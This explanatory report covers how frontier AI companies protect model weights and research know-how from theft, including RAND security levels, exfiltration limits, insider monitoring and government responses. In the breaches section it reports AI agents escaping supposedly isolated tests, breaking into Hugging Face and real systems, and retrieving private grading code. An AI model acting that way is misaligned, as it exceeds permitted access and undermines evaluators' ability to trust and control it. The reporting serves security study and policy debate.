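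An outsider can occasionally recover some of a model's weights by querying it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the public interface for under $20. That layer is a tiny part of a model, and OpenAI changed the interface to make the attack harder.

### Five attackers and five security levels

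RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL). The levels are cumulative, and a company reaches one when it can probably stop the matching class of attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Some of the defences it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
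| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 professionals, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
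| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 professionals, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A rival's spies belong to the third class of attacker, so a company at SL2 has not prepared for them or for a dishonest employee. RAND is also more cautious about the top level. It says that systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

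The experts also scored how likely a single operation was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic defences. Eight methods looked infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. A low score can be misleading, though, because states can try again. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

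$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

RAND's fourth class consists of groups that can run over 100 operations a year, though not all against one company.

The scores date from 2024, before AI agents could do much hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations. A small criminal group with a strong model may now be able to use methods that RAND's experts expected only from larger groups. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems, so it is unclear whether attackers or defenders have gained more.

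Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the framework's five levels to research know-how in 2026 and added six methods of attack. They warn, for example, that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could show employees work they have no permission to see. They also expect a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the highest level into a standard that companies could adopt, and that the Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure computing clusters.

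### How the main protections work

Every copy of the weights gives an intruder another place to steal them from. RAND recommends keeping them on a limited number of monitored servers and never on laptops. Most researchers can still do their work through an interface that runs the model but doesn't let them download the weights. A company that serves customers around the world can't keep just one copy, because it has to run the model on many machines, often in a cloud provider's data centres.

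Encryption makes a stolen disk useless to anyone without the key. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights before using them, so an intruder who controls the machine can read them from its memory while the model is running. With confidential computing, the processor keeps data encrypted in main memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. Before the machine receives the key, it has to send a signed description of its hardware and software to the server that holds the key. If anything has changed, the server doesn't send the key.

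RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, although it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated an attack on it called TEE.fail. They connected equipment costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory chips, and recovered the keys that the processor uses to sign its description. An attacker with those keys can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The attack requires physical access to a server, so companies that use confidential computing still need guards at the data centre.

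Requiring two people to approve any copying protects against a single dishonest employee and an intruder who has taken over a single account. Suppose 50 people can copy the weights and each has a 1% chance of being dishonest. The chance that at least one is dishonest is about 40%. If copying takes two people, a thief needs a dishonest partner, and the chance that at least two of the 50 are dishonest is about 9%. With 20 people, the two figures fall to 18% and just under 2%.

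Some RAND experts wanted to cut access to the weights to a few tens of people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Two-person approval fails if the second person approves every request out of habit, or if an intruder can alter the software that asks for approval.

### Limiting outgoing data

A weights file is huge, so a company can slow down a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold it. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in

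$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{9}} = 8{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}$$

At 1 megabit per second, the same copy would take about 93 days. Security staff would have three months to notice, and the company might have released a better model by then. A thief who would accept a slightly worse model could halve the time by first compressing each weight to half a byte.

Setting the limit on outgoing data is harder for a company with customers, because it must also leave room for the model's answers. Suppose a company's models write a trillion tokens a day at about four bytes each, or roughly 370 megabits per second. A single limit for the whole company would have to allow at least that rate, which is enough to carry out all the weights in six hours, so it would be almost useless.

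Limiting each server separately works much better. A server that holds a full copy of the model and writes 5,000 tokens a second needs only 160 kilobits per second to send its answers. At that rate, an intruder would need about 19 months to copy out the weights. But an intruder who controlled 100 such servers could send a different part of the file through each and finish in about six days.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about limiting outgoing data from the systems that hold the weights. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and hardly affect customers, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. How well the limits work depends largely on how many servers an intruder could take over without anyone noticing. Anthropic evidently sees some value in them, since it said in May 2025 that it had started using them.

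None of these measures protects know-how. A page describing a valuable research idea takes up about 3,000 bytes, which could be sent in a fortieth of a second at 1 megabit per second. A limit strict enough to stop that would also stop employees from sending email.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that ties security to what a model can do. Anthropic's has changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 included a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), designed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees from stealing model weights. The standard did not cover state hackers who target Anthropic specifically. A revision on May 14 also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Eight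 days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 to its new model, Claude Opus 4.

That exclusion applies to some of the employees best placed to steal the weights. Critics have also questioned whether the standard covers corporate espionage by Anthropic's cloud suppliers. Amazon and Google run data centres that Anthropic uses, and both also develop their own models. The critics worry that a senior executive at one of them could order someone to copy Claude's weights. The policy required Anthropic to document how its models met the standard in a partner's data centre. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried such a theft.

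Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain ASL-3 protections or better and to fund research into much stronger security. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees.

Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. It won't promise to reach that level alone, because if careful companies paused to improve their security, the least careful ones would set the pace. This commitment is weaker than the one in its old policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model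 reached the next level.

The industry recommendation may be too weak for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic wants developers of these models to show that even attackers backed by top-tier states couldn't cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. But SL4 covers only those states' standard operations, and such a model would probably be a top-priority target.

Anthropic also suggests that companies bound by the same credible safety rules needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. That makes sense for preventing catastrophes, but a company that followed the advice could still have its most valuable product stolen by a well-regulated rival.

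The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. Models that reach High require controls such as layered defences, restricted access and independent audits. OpenAI said it would halt development of a model that reached Critical until it had defined sufficient protections. It did not tie its controls to RAND's security levels or list which attackers they should stop, which makes the commitment hard to check. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

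The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's security levels directly. It recommended SL2 for models that could help significantly with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a model could reach the weapons threshold without the framework recommending that DeepMind defend its weights against dishonest staff. Like Anthropic, DeepMind argued that one company's security achieves much less if the others don't match it.

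None of the three companies publishes an independently verified RAND level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that companies don't state this publicly. If the estimate is right, most of them could stop opportunistic hackers but were still building defences against industrial spies.

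### Anthropic delays a training run

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), he wanted to protect the company's model weights better and do more work on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Over 100 technical employees moved away from work on more capable models as part of the effort.

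No specific incident prompted Anthropic's decision to delay training its latest model, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much so far. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company had been public for less than two weeks, so one day's trading is weak evidence of what investors think about security.

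Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller experiments continue during the delay, which would explain why it slows progress so little. Lifland considers Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) a step in the right direction but wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

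### Breaches that have become public

The best-known intrusion at a frontier company was at OpenAI. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the hack in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner, who was still at OpenAI, later wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to keep out foreign spies. A limit on outgoing data would not have helped, since a discussion of research methods is only a few pages of text.

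Suppliers and configuration errors have also exposed AI companies' data. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, which analysed its web traffic, had copied names, email addresses and other details of some customers of its developer service. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with chat histories and secret access keys in it. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch, but it is unclear whether anyone else had found it first.

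Some of the intruders in 2026 were AI agents. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of them had joined the attack from a supposedly isolated test. Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

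Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three similar but smaller incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because an outside evaluator had set up a test environment incorrectly. Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models' own behaviour. None of these agents is known to have taken weights or worked for a rival, but an agent that can escape a test environment could also help an intruder break in.

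Two sets of weights have leaked. Neither leak involved a break-in, and in both cases the developer had given outsiders a copy of the file. In early 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted the file online within about a week. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models. RAND cites these cases as one or arguably two irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

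As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known theft of weights from a frontier company that was trying to keep them secret. That is only modest evidence that the weights are safe. RAND says that most highly capable attackers stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, and national security experts told its researchers that most major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The owner would also have little reason to suspect a theft if a state ran the stolen model on its own computers.

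### Is the highest level worth the cost?

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Except for the copies that serve customers, the weights would have to stay on a network with no outside connection. Approved staff could enter the room but could not take large amounts of data out. Engineers could not plug in an outside device to repair a serious fault, even while customers waited. Someone would still have to develop suitable hardware for the copies that serve customers.

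People who want companies to aim for SL5 mainly argue that a company will start too late if it waits until a model is valuable enough to attract a top-priority attack. Nobody can take back stolen weights, and secure buildings and specially designed hardware take years to prepare. Aschenbrenner made this case in 2024, calling for data centres with no outside connections and physical security like that of a military base.

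Experts disagree about whether efforts to protect model weights would work. Some told RAND that SL3 was already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Sceptics add that a graded standard mostly tests whether a company enforces its rules, which may have gaps. But the strongest pessimism goes too far, because a defence that an intelligence agency can eventually beat may still force it to spend more and risk exposing its people. Some advocates use a more modest standard, under which a top-priority Chinese effort would fail 80% to 90% of the time over two years.

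The companies have not published a price for SL5, but a rough calculation suggests that money would be a smaller obstacle than speed. If the extra security added 5% to Anthropic's computing bill, it would have cost about $500 million in the third quarter of 2026, when the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing. If it also slowed research by 10% for three years, it would set the company back 3.6 months. That is close to the four months by which the best free models trailed closed ones in early 2026. A company that adopted SL5 alone could lose about as much of its lead as a thief would gain by stealing a model already on sale.

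The loss looks more acceptable if every leading company has to meet the same standard, since none would fall behind the others. Developers outside the rules would still catch up, which is a serious objection for anyone worried mainly about China. The case for SL5 is also stronger for unreleased models, especially those that do research, because a thief would gain more from them and no customers need access. A company could isolate those first and leave its public chatbot at a lower level, though its researchers would still work under the restrictions.

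## How do companies keep know-how from leaking through their staff, and what does that cost?

Frontier companies limit how many people can see each project, monitor what staff do with files, and publish less than they used to. Limiting access probably helps most, because someone who never learned a method can't sell it or take it to a new job. The companies have published almost nothing about how well these measures work. The main drawbacks are slower research and less outside scrutiny of safety, and staff may also come under suspicion for being born abroad.

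### Tents and closed buildings

Compartmentalisation means giving each person access only to the information their work requires. OpenAI calls its version "tenting". Employees can't see a project's code or data until the company has "read them into" it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report from that July. Staff developing o1, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss the project only with colleagues who also had access, The Decoder reports.

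By mid-2025 OpenAI had also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive laboratories and cut some internal systems off from outside networks. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI sped up this work after DeepSeek released R1 that January. OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Limiting which staff can see a project would not stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs.

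*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times article from November 2026 that describes physical "tented spaces" and turnstiles in OpenAI's offices. Private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules, so visitors don't have to walk past a research team's whiteboards.

Meta's controls are stricter still. When Superintelligence Labs was new, in mid-2025, staff needed special badges and had to pass two layers of security to get in, Kalley Huang reported in *The People With Power at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. According to Constantin, by November 2026 the laboratory was in a Menlo Park building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents needed approval in advance to enter.

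Badges don't help much when someone with authority invites a guest in. In Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, a reporter describes walking through the restricted area during a visit to interview Mark Zuckerberg. He saw whiteboards that might have held plans for the next model but couldn't decipher them, though a machine learning engineer might have been able to.

### Why the number of people matters

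Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and that one person's decision doesn't affect another's. The chance of at least one leak is then

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 5\%$$

for 1,000 people and for 50. The 0.1% is invented, since nobody knows the real rate. Independence is also an assumption, and it fails if, say, one recruiter approaches a whole team or a bad reorganisation angers many people at once. Leaks would then come in clusters. For the same average risk per person, more years would pass without a leak, but the bad years would be worse.

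Fifty is a realistic size for a small team. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's TBD Lab, the group that works on the company's largest models, had about 50 members in September 2025. More people can presumably see some of the lab's work, because other staff have to run its computers and approve its budget.

The risk of a leak also grows over time, so a secret that must last five years can be shared with far fewer people than one that will be out of date in six months.

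| People who know the secret | Chance of a leak in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% |

Tents do more to limit the damage from a leak than to prevent one. Suppose the company divides 1,000 researchers into 20 tents of 50, each with its own project. The chance that somebody leaks something during the year is still 63%, but a leaker can now give away only one project instead of all 20.

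### Can research be kept apart from products?

An obvious first step is to separate research from product teams. People who design the ChatGPT app need a working model and a description of what it can do, but they don't need to know which training runs failed. Designers, sales staff and customer support staff can all do their jobs without access to confidential research if they use the model only through an interface.

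But research and products often use the same base model. The engineers who turn it into a chatbot may need to know what went into pre-training to fix a fault, and researchers need to hear what problems customers found. Each exchange gives another person at least some knowledge of the restricted research.

Shared code is a bigger problem. OpenAI has kept most of its code in a single store, called a monorepo, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation that draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. A monorepo makes it easier for engineers to change a shared component and test everything that depends on it. But anyone with access to the code could also see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The code's density may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents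 can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the monorepo contains neither model weights nor critical details of its models.

Internal AI tools can also undermine the separation. A court filing alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former engineer awaiting trial over a hidden recorder, used one to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. If the allegation is true, he may not have needed to break into any system to get this information. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

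### Vetting and monitoring

SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had stepped up its vetting of staff by July 2025, and Anthropic told the Financial Times in November 2026 that its own vetting was strict. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that security specialists also recommend checking people's social contacts and finances, and even giving them lie-detector tests. But a 1988 federal law forbids most private American employers to use lie detectors on applicants. Vetting can't predict what will happen to people after they join. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic warns that states and competitors could pressure existing employees.

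Companies therefore monitor staff as well. According to Huxiu, OpenAI advertised for a senior security investigator with experience using tools for collecting security logs from across the company, looking for sensitive data on its way out, and flagging people whose behaviour suddenly changes. The investigator combines the results with access records and interviews, sometimes over several months.

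Google has used a system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious patterns in employees' activity and document access, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. Google researchers explained in a 2024 paper that Facade evaluates each action in context, including what the employee and their colleagues usually do. It should flag a salesman who starts reading about chip design. Linwei Ding, who began copying chip documents about four years after Facade was introduced, would have been much harder to detect because he needed those documents for his job.

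### Former spies and training

Counterintelligence means finding and thwarting other people's spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives hiring figures that Reuters compiled using data from the company Revelio Labs.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

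Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. If all 56 people Anthropic hired over the three years stayed and earned the top figure, they would cost $28 million a year, about what the company spent on computing every six hours in the third quarter of 2026. The constraint is a shortage of experienced people. A former Secret Service agent told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of suitable people.

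In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as global head of corporate security, and it has also recruited from the CIA, according to Constantin. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Huxiu found that OpenAI wanted its investigators to have three years' experience in early 2024, but by late 2026 it wanted eight, plus a US government security clearance.

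The Korea Daily reported in October 2026 that AI companies train staff to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them. It said OpenAI's briefings cover honeypots, in which an agent uses romance or sex to get close to a target. In one historical example, foreign intelligence sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms. Real approaches are usually less dramatic. Eric O'Neill, formerly of the FBI, told Fortune that they may begin with a conference or a business introduction, and that the other person rarely starts by asking for secrets.

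Training is least useful for people nobody dares to correct, such as senior executives. Huxiu reports that security teams have no veto over executives and that about 90% of companies ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive.

### Publishing less

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules in 2025, according to seven current and former scientists who spoke to the Financial Times (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI have to wait six months before publication, and authors often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). One researcher said DeepMind would not release the Transformer papers today.

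Free models have recently trailed closed ones by about six months, so a paper delayed that long would often describe something rivals had already worked out. Other scientists would still be able to read it eventually. They lose more when a paper never passes the review, and some of those papers may contain bad news. Former researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Withholding the work on Google's own models protects the company's reputation more than its know-how. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

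The new rules may also have driven some researchers away. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an analysis by the data company Zeki, which found that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 only about two. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter rules.

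That doesn't show the rules caused it. Staff also blamed low morale and rivals' offers of cash and shares. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025, though it doesn't publish the details of how it trains Claude either, so many researchers seem willing to accept secrecy. But if even a few people left because they couldn't publish, the policy partly caused the kind of leak it was meant to prevent. About 60% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and each of them knows far more than a paper would have revealed.

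### Slower research

The case for tents assumes that researchers don't need to know what colleagues in other tents are doing, which is often wrong. In the example with 1,000 researchers, 499,500 pairs could compare notes. Dividing the researchers into 20 tents leaves 24,500 pairs, or about 5%. Most of the separated pairs would never have talked anyway, but from some of those conversations a team would have learned that another had already tried its idea and failed, which a new project needs to know as much as a thief does.

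For OpenAI's staff, access to information "got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, according to SiliconANGLE. The person said the company had since become better at giving people access to only the parts they needed. This takes continuing work, because someone has to decide who needs what and revise those decisions whenever a project changes.

Better security also takes engineers away from other work. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI that April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is intense. That is one former employee's opinion, but the five people who spoke to Reuters also described years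 of warnings that management seemed to rank below keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

### What safety researchers can tell outsiders

Rules against sharing know-how also apply to employees who want outsiders to check whether a model is safe. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

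Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

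OpenAI has not said what information the three shared, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Either way, an employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs over contacts with outsiders, and isn't told what was allowed, has good reason to say less to the next evaluator. The three wrote that they feared this would happen.

The law gives limited protection to employees who share secrets with outside evaluators. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. An evaluator such as METR is neither, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, what evaluators may see and which employees may speak to them freely.

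### Suspicion by nationality

Many of the people who build frontier models in the United States were born elsewhere. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Labs in 2025, it named 11 new researchers. All were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to the New York Times.

The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, shows what can go wrong when investigators concentrate on one country. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others accused academics of failing to disclose ties to China. When the department ended the programme, the official in charge said it had created a harmful perception of bias, though he found no evidence that prejudice had driven the cases.

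Fear spread well beyond the defendants. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in late 2021 and early 2022. About 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower.

Evidence from AI companies is mostly anecdotal. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that about 40% of his reason for leaving was Anthropic's public description of China as an adversarial nation. He did not accuse the company of mistreating him, but a rival still gained an experienced researcher. Leopold Aschenbrenner described nearly the opposite problem at OpenAI. He said that after he warned the board about security, human resources staff told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI has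 disputed much of his account. Staff who expect to be accused of prejudice may keep quiet about a real weakness, which is another reason to have rules that apply to everyone.

Suppose, for illustration, that 400 of a company's 1,000 researchers come from a country whose government recruits spies, and that each of them has a 0.2% chance of leaking in a given year, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. The chance of at least one leak in the whole company that year is then about 75%. Excluding all 400 would lose the company two-fifths of its researchers and still leave a 45% chance. If the company instead limited a secret to 50 people, the chance of that secret leaking would be under 10%, even if all 50 came from that country. Limiting access therefore protects a given secret far better than excluding people by nationality, even when nationality is assumed to double the risk.

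### The case for tighter security

People who want stricter controls can point to how loose the old ones were. The consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed insiders at several frontier companies in 2024, and its chief executive described staff taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work (The Washington Times, 2024). Reuters' sources said OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, two widely used online services. OpenAI and one of those sources say the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

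Stricter limits on access can also protect innocent employees. If a method known to 1,000 people turns up at a rival, all of them are possible suspects, and investigators may be tempted to start with the foreigners. Restricting the method to 50 people would spare the other 950 from having to explain themselves. Monitoring can help too, because a log of who opened a file can clear someone whom colleagues suspect only because of an accent.

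The harm to research and safety also depends partly on how companies design their restrictions. OpenAI has apparently made its tents less rigid, and a company can let outside evaluators test a model's behaviour without telling them how it was trained. This works less well when the evaluators are assessing how much AI speeds up research, because the know-how is part of the evidence.

### Do the measures work?

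Nobody outside the companies can compare leaks before and after a security measure is introduced, and the companies may not know about most leaks. More alerts from monitoring software could mean that more people are stealing or that the software has improved.

OpenAI's Strawberry project is a partial test of tenting. In July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, Reuters revealed the project's codename and some of its aims after seeing an internal document. But it also reported that how Strawberry worked was a closely kept secret even inside OpenAI. Tenting apparently protected the part a competitor most wanted, though this doesn't rule out espionage, since a spy would not have published the findings.

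Monitoring has a mixed record. xAI says its monitoring quickly caught Xuechen Li's alleged copying, but Google's missed most of Ding's. Controls on staff also don't prevent leaks through suppliers. Huxiu reports that people testing the security of an outside system that Anthropic uses reached meeting notes and salary information within 12 hours.

The American atomic bomb project shows how hard it is to stop someone who has passed the checks from leaking secrets. General Leslie Groves compartmentalised the project, but Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to let scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory discuss their work fairly freely, because they needed one another's ideas. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom British security had cleared, worked there and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Stricter compartments might have reduced what he could pass on, but he would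 still have known a great deal because he worked on the bomb's design.

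## What do governments do about spying on AI companies?

The US government warns AI companies about foreign spies, investigates suspected theft and tests some models for security flaws. It has imposed sanctions over the theft of Google's trade secrets. It has also threatened Chinese companies with sanctions over distillation, but had not imposed them by mid-November 2026. The bills in Congress are not yet law, and no general federal law sets a minimum level of security for frontier companies' models.

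### Warnings, investigations and tests

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, promised that the administration would help American AI companies detect distillation, build defences and find ways to punish offenders (AP, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026). He said in his memo that the government would tell companies who was behind distillation attempts and how they worked (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The NSA, CISA and FBI partly kept that promise in their September advisory, which named six Chinese companies and recommended defences.

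Because the accused companies can read public advisories, agencies have to leave out anything that would reveal their sources. They can be more specific in private briefings. The FBI has field office coordinators who work with companies, and the armed forces have their own investigative agencies, such as the Air Force Office of Special Investigations, that help protect military technology.

The FBI has moved quickly once a company reported a suspect. Agents searched Linwei Ding's house the day after Google contacted them, and they arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan nine days after the recorder was found at OpenAI. But the company has to notice something and decide to report it. OpenAI's executives chose not to tell the FBI about the 2023 break-in to the company's messaging systems.

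The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models. In 2025 its staff found two flaws in ChatGPT's agent that could let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. Their attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Tests like these protect customers more than research secrets. The NSA published advice on protecting model weights in 2024, but companies don't have to follow it.

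Companies also recruit people who know how the agencies work. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024. Ma reports that in 2025 Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director, and Dave Luber, a former NSA head of cybersecurity, as advisers. These recruits can't pass on classified information, but they know which officials to contact.

### Does the help flow only one way?

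DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that some executives say the government's help is often one-sided. Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies. Both could be right, because an investigator may use a company's logs to identify a spy and still be unable to tell the company much. The evidence may be classified, a warning could reach the suspect, and naming an employee on suspicion alone could get an innocent person fired.

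The public record supports the executives on distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of it in February 2026, two months before Kratsios's memo and almost seven months before the agencies' advisory, which repeated one of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic may have received private warnings that nobody has mentioned publicly.

Governments prosecute people accused of stealing AI companies' secrets. In March 2024, the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputing systems while secretly working with two companies in China. Prosecutors added economic espionage charges in February 2025, alleging that he intended to benefit the Chinese government.

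Companies could warn one another more often, but they aren't sure what antitrust law lets competitors share. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar worry in 2014 by saying that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress added legal protection for such sharing in 2015. Just Security recommends the same two steps for distillation, which would cost little.

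### Penalties in force and penalties on paper

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Ding's company and four entities connected to MiraclePlus | Penalise them for allegedly taking part in or supporting the theft from Google | In force since October 2026 |
| Export controls on advanced chips | Restrict sales to China | In force since 2022, with many changes |
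| Trade restrictions on companies accused of distillation | Require a licence to export American technology to them | None known |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Publish a list of distillers and allow sanctions | A House committee approved it in April; not law |
| NIST distillation bill | Provide guidance and bring companies together | Proposed in October; not law |
| China FIREWALL Act | Ban Chinese models from federal agencies | Introduced in October; not law |
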